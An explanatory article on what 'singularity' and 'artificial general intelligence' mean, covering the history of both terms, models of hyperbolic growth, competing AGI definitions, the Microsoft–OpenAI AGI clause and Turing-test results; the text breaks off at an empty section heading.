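# Did AI reach a singularity in 2025? What the word means, and why there is no agreed test for AGI

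## What does "singularity" mean?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes too fast for humans to predict or control. Some technologists and headline writers forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would bring it about in or around 2025. Whether the singularity happened depends on the definition, because the same year can meet one definition but not another.

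An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers rather than from rules written by a programmer. *Training* sets those numbers. Developers run the model on huge amounts of text, images or practice problems and adjust the numbers little by little to improve the output. *Compute* is the computing power used to train and run a model. An *agent* is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out a job in many steps. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, though people disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the system must perform.

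### Von Neumann, Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a mathematician who helped to found computing. They had discussed how ever faster technological progress and the changes it made to human life seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The remark is a single sentence in a long memoir, with no reference to thinking machines or a date. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no proper value, as 1/x has none at x = 0. An *essential* singularity is one near which the function approaches neither a finite value nor infinity. Nobody can say now whether von Neumann meant "essential" in this strict sense.

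The British statistician I. J. Good brought machines into the idea with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). It opens with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", which Good defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The philosopher David Chalmers spells out the steps in *The Singularity* (2010). If people design a machine more intelligent than themselves, it will also be better than they are at designing machines. It can therefore design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design, and so more intelligent than itself, since people designed it. The same reasoning applies to every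 later machine. If each machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected von Neumann's word with Good's machine. He first spoke of a "technological singularity" on a conference panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, the earliest use listed under *Singularity* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, he wrote, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His complaint was partly professional, because a writer who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

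Ten years later, Vinge (1993) turned the complaint into a forecast. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, written for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he expected the technical means of creating superhuman intelligence to exist within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." The event is the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, which Vinge thought could happen in four ways: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected progress to be much faster afterward, because the new minds could create still better ones even more quickly.

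Vinge distinguished his view from that of von Neumann, who seemed to him to have ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He quoted Good's passage at length, including a proviso that Chalmers's quotation leaves out, that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need to make only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century.

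The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership and changed its meaning again. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and so deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to a general "law of accelerating returns", under which each advance makes the next one easier, so information technology improves exponentially. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of fundamental technical change doubles every decade, and calculated that the twenty-first century would therefore produce about 20,000 years' worth of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Superhuman AI is a major part of his prediction, but he treats it as one product of an exponential trend that began long before computers.

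Kurzweil's 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, defines the singularity more specifically, as the event in which people merge with AI by extending their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud. Based on long-term trends, it puts this at around 2045. Kurzweil expects human-level AI earlier. He told the radio programme Science Friday that in 1999 he had predicted that by 2029 a computer would reach AGI and pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. People often confuse the two forecasts. A 2011 *New Yorker* article, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, described Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when AI becomes at least as strong as humankind, which is much closer to Vinge's event than to Kurzweil's.

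### Three schools and three senses

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to people mixing these ideas together into what he called "Singularity paste". Yudkowsky (2007) separated three schools of thought and gave each a core claim and a strong claim. Chalmers later sorted the uses of the word differently, by the strength of the claim. In the loose sense, ever faster technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, which Chalmers regards as the core one, Good's mechanism produces an intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. The table compares the two schemes.

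| Yudkowsky's school | Core claim | Strong claim | Nearest sense in Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to the pace of the future | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date its milestones fairly precisely | Loose (the rapid change) |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than human ones will make a future that differs in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future | Loose (the unpredictable consequences) |
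| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make minds smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | The loop runs away and yields superintelligence before it meets physical limits | Moderate |
| No school | | Speed and intelligence become infinite at a finite date | Strict |

Chalmers's loose sense fits Yudkowsky's division imperfectly because it includes two schools that Yudkowsky wanted to keep apart. He had good reason to separate them, since the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends today's computing trends to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge's school, which holds that nobody can foresee what such minds will do. That forecast also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because minds running at the speed of transistors would outpace the old trend. A forecaster therefore needs a further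 argument to combine a precise date from Kurzweil with Good's intelligence explosion.

Chalmers distinguishes a *speed* explosion, in which machines think faster, from an *intelligence* explosion, in which they think better. Either could happen without the other, and the distinction matters for what anyone could measure. To specify what "better" means, he uses AI+ for a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, for one at least as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. The moderate singularity is the passage from AI+ to AI++. A machine that only equals people has not made that passage, so AGI and the singularity are separate events even on the reading that puts them closest together. People contest every premise of the argument that this passage would follow.

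The word also has meanings outside these three schools. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, collected nine meanings, including a crisis of rising complexity and a shift to a new form of social organisation. Another is close to the opposite of runaway growth. It defines the singularity as the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, when progress is fastest and starts to slow down. In this sense, a singularity can already have happened without anyone noticing. Sandberg reports that D. J. LePoire fitted S-curves to the history of physics and found a midpoint in 1925. Yudkowsky objected that this usage is only a definition and implies nothing about why the moment should matter. Sandberg also notes that some critics would drop the word altogether, and that it has led people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume it involves a literal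 infinity. Few if any proponents claim that it does. Kurzweil says outright that the word is a metaphor and that exponential growth does not imply infinity.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

The mathematical sense of "singularity" separates two kinds of growth that people lump together in everyday talk of "exponential progress." Let x be a growing quantity, such as the efficiency of AI software, and let dx/dt be the rate at which it grows.

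If dx/dt = kx, the rate of growth is proportional to the quantity itself, so the percentage growth per year and the doubling time stay constant. This is exponential growth, as in a savings account with a fixed rate of interest. Its formula is x = x₀e^(kt), where x₀ is the starting value. The quantity eventually becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

If dx/dt = kx², the percentage growth per year is proportional to x. This is hyperbolic growth. Under this equation, the reciprocal, 1/x, falls by exactly k every year. If x starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year, the reciprocal falls from 1 to zero in ten years, at which point x is infinite. An exponential curve with the same start and the same k reaches 2.7 in that time.

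| Years elapsed | dx/dt = 0.1x | dx/dt = 0.1x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.72 | infinite |

The exponential column doubles every 6.9 years forever. In the hyperbolic column, the first doubling takes 5 years, the next 2.5, and the next 1.25, so infinitely many doublings fit inside ten years. At year 1 the two curves agree to two decimals, so someone with a year or two of noisy data could not tell which curve the quantity was following.

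Chalmers's speed explosion has the same structure. He quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work. Once AI systems do the work and run on the processors they design, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed would pass every finite level within four years. Chalmers says that the laws of physics forbid this, but that such a process could still push speed and intelligence a very long way before physical limits stopped it.

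In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that growth proportional to any power of x above 1 reaches infinity at a finite date. The date depends heavily on the power. With the numbers above, lowering the power from 2 to 1.1 moves the date from ten years away to a hundred. Ord also describes a class of curves that most models of AI progress leave out. If growth is proportional to x times the logarithm of x, the quantity eventually outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity. A shrinking doubling time therefore doesn't prove that a mathematical singularity lies ahead. Kurzweil's "double exponential", in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows exponentially, belongs to this class. Sandberg points out that it belongs there only because computing resources in Kurzweil's equations grow at a steady rate of their own. If growing knowledge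 also sped up the supply of computers, the same equations would reach infinity at a finite date.

### The date that von Foerster calculated

The best-known attempt to find a singularity in real data looked at human population growth. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) began *Doomsday*, a paper in *Science*, with the usual assumption in population biology that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply, compete and level off. The researchers, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, suggested that the opposite might be true of a species that can communicate. They reasoned that people form coalitions against nature and that larger coalitions work better, so a larger population might grow faster per head.

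They tested this on 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In the best fit, growth was proportional to population raised to a power of almost exactly 2, the hyperbolic case, and the curve stayed within about 7 percent of the estimates on average. Population became infinite at 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, which works out as Friday, 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster's birthday was also 13 November. A profile in the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020) calls the formula tongue-in-cheek, and the paper has plenty of jokes, including the assurance that our great-great-grandchildren will not starve because "they will be squeezed to death", but the statistics were real. They also checked how earlier forecasters would have done with the same equation and the evidence of their own day. The forecasts seemed to be converging on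 the date, since Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

The formula held up for a while. The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, noted that in 1994, halfway from the paper to doomsday, there were more people than the formula required. Sandberg, however, dates the departure from the curve to 1970. Both can be right, because population had run ahead of the curve before its growth slowed. In 1994 it was growing at about half the 3 percent a year that the formula required, but the total was still above the curve. The blog essay *singularity as phase transition* (2011) attributes the change mostly to falling fertility. For 13 November 2025 the formula gives 179 billion people, but the world had a little over eight billion. The doomsday date, 13 November 2026, passed uneventfully three weeks ago.

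The forecast failed even though the curve fit the data well. The margin of five and a half years measured how precisely the data fixed the date if the curve was the right one, and left out the chance that the curve would stop applying. That chance could not be estimated from the 24 data points, because the trend ended when people changed how many children they had, and the formula had no term for that. The paper came close to naming the missing term when it called, in its closing pages, for a "peoplo-stat" that would bring the average family down to just above two children. The curve also fails for the distant past. Extended backwards, it gives a population of one person some 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

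Hyperbolic curves can still be useful, and this one described two millennia of population growth well. Sandberg compares such a formula to a theory of gravity that gives infinite values at some point, which physicists take as a sign that the theory stops applying there. Ord writes much the same about AI, and is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to become infinite. On this view, the date a fitted curve gives is roughly the latest by which something outside the model must change the trend, but it may be a poor guide to when that change will happen or what will cause it.

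### What an observer would see

To test whether a singularity in von Neumann's sense happened in a given year, one would look at ordinary life. If human affairs "as we know them" could not continue, wages, schools, elections and contracts would have stopped working in any recognisable way that year. The test is crude, but nobody would need a specialist to apply it.

Accelerating change is far easier to measure, but it is much less useful for identifying a particular year. If the core claim is right, a plot of computing power per dollar on a logarithmic scale gives a straight line or one that bends upwards. A straight line looks the same at every point. An exponential curve has no knee of its own, because the apparent bend moves when the axes are rescaled. This is a problem for Kurzweil's 2005 claim that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve". Finding the usual doubling time in a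 given year would confirm the trend, but the year would stand out only if the doubling time had clearly shortened. Kurzweil's merger, by contrast, would be easy to see, since it requires people who think with the help of computers connected to their brains.

On Vinge's account, a singularity first requires a system, or an enhanced person, that outdoes the best human minds at intellectual work in general. After that, informed forecasts of even the next few years should start to do no better than guesses. Technology forecasts go wrong in ordinary years too, so any failures would have to be compared with the usual level of error. Vinge also listed symptoms of the approach. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work until it caused real technological unemployment, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster (his impression was that the lag had already shrunk from decades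 in the 1960s to about eighteen months in 1993). He expected talk of the singularity to become commonplace before the event, so the word's popularity is weak evidence that the singularity has arrived, and so are the 2026 declarations by company heads that it had. If no singularity was coming, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvement.

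Evidence of Good's intelligence explosion would be found inside the laboratories that build AI. AI systems would be doing the design work, and each generation would produce the next one sooner, or make a bigger jump, than the generation before. Faster progress alone would not be enough evidence, because a company that doubles its staff and computers may also speed up. The distinguishing sign would be progress that kept accelerating while human effort and compute stayed level. Yudkowsky borrows a threshold from nuclear physics, under which self-improvement runs away if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Below that threshold, improvements still multiply for a while. If each one triggers an average of 0.9 more, one original advance becomes ten in total before the chain dies out. AI could therefore speed up its own development a great deal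 without an explosion, and for a year or two the two cases might look alike from outside.

We could observe growth approaching a singularity in the strict sense, though not the infinity itself. Doubling times would shrink. In the simplest case, each would be about half as long as the one before, and a plot of 1/x, where x is the growing quantity, would head for zero in a straight line. Ord adds a simpler measure, the time one AI system takes to produce its successor. Growth towards infinity requires that time to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every new system still took three months to train, progress could be faster than exponential, but there would be no date at which it became infinite.

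All of these tests also depend on whether a singularity is taken to be local or global, and quick or slow. A local singularity would be confined to one project, while a global one would spread through the whole economy. Someone who watched only national statistics might miss a local one for some time. In his conference notes, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge contrasted a hard takeoff, which is over in a very short time, with a soft one, which takes years and whose exact beginning and end may be "a matter of debate". Two people with the same figures could therefore disagree about whether a soft takeoff had started.

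## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean?

Most people would agree that a chess program is not an artificial general intelligence and that a machine able to do everything a person can do is one. The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 fall between these two cases, and they qualify under some definitions but not others. For several years, one of the largest partnerships in the industry depended on what counted as AGI.

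### Where the term came from

Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft conference paper about arms races. He feared that if rival powers could fully automate weapons production, each would feel pressure to start building first. He used the phrase for systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can take over nearly any part of an operation that would otherwise need a human mind. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), quotes his definition.

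The phrase did not catch on until other people invented it again. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about machines with broad abilities, with the working title "Real AI". In *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Goertzel said he thought this title too edgy because narrow AI is also real. He asked friends for something better, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Burnell and colleagues, who include Legg, date the suggestion to 2001. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel dates it to "2002 or so" and says he learned of Gubrud's paper only years later.

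Kurzweil's term at the time was "strong AI". Goertzel disliked it because it implied that every existing system, including the chess computer Deep Blue, was "weak", and because philosophers already used it for a claim about whether machines have minds. "General" also recalled the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure.

The book's definition was quite different from Gubrud's. Goertzel and Pennachin required a system to have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. They did not mention human beings, so a machine could qualify while being much less able than a person. Most later definitions lean towards either Gubrud's concern with whether a machine could replace people or Goertzel and Pennachin's with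 whether it could learn something new.

### Matching the human mind

The most common definitions compare AI with people across mental tasks in general. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google's version, "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". This definition doesn't cover manual work, how the machine gets its results, or whether it is conscious.

Deciding which humans to compare the system with is difficult. Fletcher and Khan point out that the comparison could be with the best person at each task, an average person, a person picked at random, or humanity as a whole. A system could pass one of these tests years before another. The word "most" is also hard to apply, because nobody has a list of all cognitive tasks from which to count a majority.

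Burnell and colleagues try to fix both problems. They divide cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text, movements and computer actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. An AI system would take the same tests as a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. Most of these tests do not exist yet. The resulting profile would give the share of people the system beats on each faculty.

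A system that scored above the median on all ten abilities would match at least half the sample in each. One at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost everyone in the sample, although the researchers would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions. The profile keeps the ten scores separate, so strong reasoning cannot make up for poor memory. A 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues also uses ten abilities but combines the scores into one percentage.

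### Doing most of the paid work

OpenAI's charter, published in 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on performance at work, so a system can qualify whether or not it thinks like a human.

The definition leaves out unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, and doesn't say how to measure "most". Ten software engineers on $200,000 a year earn as much in total as fifty cleaners on $40,000. Automating either group counts equally if work is measured by wages, but automating the cleaners counts five times as much if it is measured by number of workers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, uses wages. In his "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe, an AI agent passes if an employer tries it out in a job and decides to hire it without knowing that it is a machine.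 Mann uses the term "transformative AI", rather than AGI, for agents that can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by wages.

It is also unclear whether AGI must be able to do manual labour. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the definition gradually narrowed. AGI at first meant a machine that could do any human task, including making coffee and fixing a car. As robotics fell behind, many people in the field limited it to tasks done at a computer, and more recently to most of the *economically valuable* tasks done at a computer. (The article dates the term to the mid-twentieth century. The ambition does go back that far, but the phrase appeared some forty years later.) Under the narrowest definition, a system could be an AGI even if people still had to do all the plumbing, nursing and building.

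The charter's definition uses the plural "systems", so a thousand specialised programs, each better than people at one job, might also satisfy it together without any of them being general.

### Learning new skills efficiently

In 2019 the software engineer François Chollet proposed that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. According to Fletcher and Khan's summary, he objected to the usual tests because developers can raise a system's performance on a task with enough data or tuning. The resulting score is then weak evidence of how the system would handle something unfamiliar.

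Suppose two players reach the same standard at a new board game, one after ten hours of practice and the other after the equivalent of ten thousand years. They would score the same on a test of skill, but Chollet would rank the first far higher if neither started with built-in knowledge of similar games. A fair comparison must therefore account for what each system knew at the start, how much it practiced, and how much the new task differs from the old ones. Chollet built a set of visual puzzles, ARC-AGI, to test how efficiently systems learn.

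In the same year, Pei Wang, another AI researcher, proposed a related definition of intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while short of knowledge and resources. By both definitions, a calculator is not intelligent, however fast it is, because it never gets better at anything. Neither definition accounts for usefulness. A machine that learned as efficiently as a child but so far knew only what a child knows would do well by Chollet's standard, even though it could not do an adult's job.

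### Doing well in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition that did not depend on human beings at all. In words, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In symbols, it is a sum over every environment μ in the set E:

**Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)**

- π is the agent, treated as a rule that chooses the next action from everything the agent has seen so far.
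- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a card game. It takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it.
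- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) gives simple environments more weight. An environment that takes a 10-bit program to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weights have to shrink because E is infinite, and equal weights would make the sum infinite too.

Nobody can compute the result exactly. To know K(μ), one must show that no shorter program produces the same environment, which means finding out what every shorter program does. Some of them run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify which. A search can keep improving its estimate by finding shorter programs without ever establishing that it has found the shortest. This is why Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure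 "only asymptotically computable". As a practical substitute, they test an agent on a random sample of programs. Legg and Hutter had said that a definition should ideally be formal, objective and usable as a real test. Theirs is formal, but it cannot be used directly as a test.

The measure's objectivity is debatable. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects this justification for the weights. The objection is serious because the environments people care about, such as a hospital or a law firm, are so complicated that each counts for almost nothing in the sum. The value of K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language shifts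 K by a limited amount, but this can be enough to reverse the ranking of two agents.

The formula also has no threshold for AGI. It gives every agent a number, so we could use it to tell which of two systems is more intelligent, but not whether either is an AGI.

### Levels instead of a line

*Levels of AGI*, by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), replaces the single threshold with ratings for performance (how well a system does a task) and generality (how many kinds of task it can do). An *Emerging* system is about as good as an unskilled person or slightly better. A *Competent* system reaches the median of adults who have the relevant skill, an *Expert* system the 90th percentile, and a *Virtuoso* system the 99th. A *Superhuman* system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, so Deep Blue can be a narrow Virtuoso without being AGI at any level.

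The general versions require ability at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning new skills. In *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026, Todd defends comparing AI with skilled adults. He argues that AI can already beat a randomly chosen person at many things, but employers do not hire randomly chosen people. He reports that even the paper's 2025 update placed the best systems at the Emerging level.

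The scheme lets people say that AI has improved without claiming that it has reached AGI. It does not specify which tasks belong in the "wide range" or how to sample them, as Fletcher and Khan complain, so two assessors could put the same system on different levels.

### One system under every definition

A system could be excellent at mathematics and programming and able to use what it reads during a session, but keep nothing afterward and have no body. Some real claims about AGI concern similar systems. Fletcher and Khan report that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some current models may already be a kind of AGI, and has said that Anthropic's model Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers.

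| Definition | Is the system an AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud | No | Most operations need people for more than mathematics and code |
| Goertzel and Pennachin | Probably not | It can solve new problems, but does not retain what it learns from them |
| Google's "most cognitive tasks" | Unclear | It depends on the list of tasks and on its other abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues | No | It would fall below the median on learning, and probably on memory |
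| OpenAI's charter | No | Mathematics and code make up a small part of paid work |
| Chollet | Unclear | Its skills may come from vast training, so it needs a test on unfamiliar tasks |
| Legg and Hutter | No yes-or-no answer | It gets a score, which suffers wherever success depends on lessons learned long before |
| Morris and colleagues | At most Emerging | It is Expert or better as a narrow system, but lacks breadth and lasting learning |

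Making the system still better at mathematics would not clearly change any of these verdicts. Lasting memory would help under nearly all of the definitions, but few would require giving the system a body. Morris and colleagues exclude physical tasks, and Legg and Hutter's formula represents an agent only as a stream of inputs and outputs. Burnell and colleagues include motor movements as part of generation. Under OpenAI's charter, how much a body matters depends on whether "work" includes manual work.

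Engineers might also fix the memory problem without changing the model. A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions, and a simple one could save notes at the end of each session and load them at the start of the next. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including the harness. They admit that this is odd, like deciding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Todd doubts the common claim that today's models are already intelligent enough and only need better software around them, because some of the gaps look to him like gaps in basic skill. Even if software is all that is missing, he argues, AGI does not exist until that software does.

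### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Researchers can leave open whether a system counts as AGI, but a commercial contract needs a date on which rights begin or end. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI technologies", according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI's published description of its structure, quoted in Fortune (2024), said that its board would determine when the company had attained AGI and that Microsoft's licences did not cover such a system. OpenAI could therefore end much of Microsoft's access by announcing that it had attained AGI.

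The charter's definition was too loose for this purpose, and the companies reportedly added a financial test. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the report, under an undisclosed 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion in total. In The Decoder's summary of the report, the agreement combined this condition with wording much like the charter's, so a system had to meet both a capability requirement and a profit requirement.

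A sum of money is easier to check than "most economically valuable work", but profit depends partly on prices, competitors and running costs, which are not properties of the machine. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect a profitable year until 2029. The reported wording also did not make clear whether OpenAI had to earn the $100 billion or only show that its systems could.

Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI early on the strength of one impressive model (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). On 28 October 2025, the two companies changed their agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration. According to Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until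 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032, even for models built after AGI, so a verified declaration could no longer cut off its access to them.

The announcement did not name the experts or specify the standard they would apply. In a joint statement with Microsoft on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had been achieved were unchanged, but again did not give the definition.

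Two months later both were gone, before anyone had tested the clause. Under the agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a now non-exclusive licence through 2032. The post does not mention AGI, but Willison inferred from the phrase about progress that the clause had ended. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reported that the companies had scrapped it, and quoted a person familiar with Microsoft's position: "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty." The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026), added that no panel remains and that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI.

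Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and later sued it, claimed in a court filing that GPT-4 and two of its variants had already achieved a form of AGI. The lawsuit might have produced a ruling on that claim, but it failed in May 2026 because Musk had brought it too late (Fortune, 2026).

### Should people stop using the term?

Some critics think the concept itself is flawed, so a better-worded definition would not help. They argue that human intelligence is specialised. People can instantly recognise a friend's face from an odd angle but struggle to multiply two four-digit numbers in their heads, because evolution prepared them only for the first task. If they are right, a machine that matched human intelligence would be specialised in the same way, not general.

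A related objection is that "general" has no neutral meaning. Anyone measuring general ability has to decide how much each task counts. OpenAI's charter uses economic value, and Legg and Hutter use simplicity. Burnell and colleagues use the known parts of the human mind, but concede that some of those parts may not matter for machines and that machines may have abilities people lack. No further fact shows which weighting is correct. Fletcher and Khan, who add that companies tend to choose definitions that suit their business, would treat AGI as a contested area of research rather than a milestone that a winning company can declare.

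The Decoder reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025. At the time, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still depended on the term. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that he does not think it matters whether AI systems are generally intelligent, because people can't tell from the label what the systems can be used for.

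Goertzel accepted the first objection long ago, writing that no real intelligence will ever be totally general but that some systems are still more general than others. This seems right, and it makes the argument much weaker. People use the word "tall" successfully every day, although it has no exact boundary and no meaning without a comparison group. A vague word becomes a problem when someone needs a precise boundary, as Microsoft did.

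Todd argues for keeping the boundary near the human level, even if its exact position is arbitrary. A system with narrower abilities than a person remains a tool that makes workers more productive, but one that can do nearly everything a person can is more like an addition to the workforce and could change the economy in ways that earlier technologies did not. He objects to calling current systems AGI partly because it makes AGI sound harmless, since people will see that little has changed and conclude that it was never a big deal.

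Even so, Todd would rather people named the specific ability they mean, such as automating software development, AI research, or most jobs that can be done remotely. Holden Karnofsky's broader alternative is "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. This term covers a system that is superb at science and poor at most other jobs, but it gives no way to recognise such a system before the change happens. None of these terms has become as popular as "AGI", although by Todd's account only about 10 percent of the public know what the letters stand for.

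The more specific terms are better for discussing the singularity. Good's feedback loop requires only that machines can design better machines. Todd thinks AI could automate AI research before it can do most other jobs. The imaginary system in the table, with its skills in mathematics and coding, might come close to automating AI research while still failing to meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, so an intelligence explosion could begin before AGI arrives.

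## Which tests for AGI have been tried, and what happened when models passed them?

Researchers have proposed tests of machine intelligence since 1950, and AI systems have now passed several of them. None of these results has persuaded the field that AGI exists, usually because a system could pass the test without having the general ability that people hoped it would reveal.

### The Turing test

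In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought was too vague to answer. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, then guesses which is the person. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would choose correctly no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes of questions.

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of this game in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a program, and after five minutes had to pick the human. A program that judges could not tell from a person would win half of its games. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 won 73 percent when the researchers told it to play a shy young person fluent in internet slang. Meta's Llama 3.1 won 56 percent with the same instructions.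 Without this persona, both models won fewer than 40 percent. ELIZA, a 1960s program that works mainly by turning the user's own statements into questions, won 23 percent, and GPT-4o won 21 percent.

GPT-4.5 clearly passed, but its pass is hard to interpret. A perfect imitation of a person would win 50 percent of games, so winning 73 percent means that GPT-4.5 fit the judges' idea of a person better than real people did. The models passed only with the instructions about slang, which gave them no new knowledge or skill. Judges also decided that ELIZA, a program that understands nothing, was the human in nearly a quarter of its games.

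In Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth calls the Turing test "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". He adds that the standard keeps shifting because what it takes to convince people changes. The test also penalises some abilities, since a machine that can multiply ten-digit numbers instantly has to hide this to pass as human.

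### Making coffee and holding down a job

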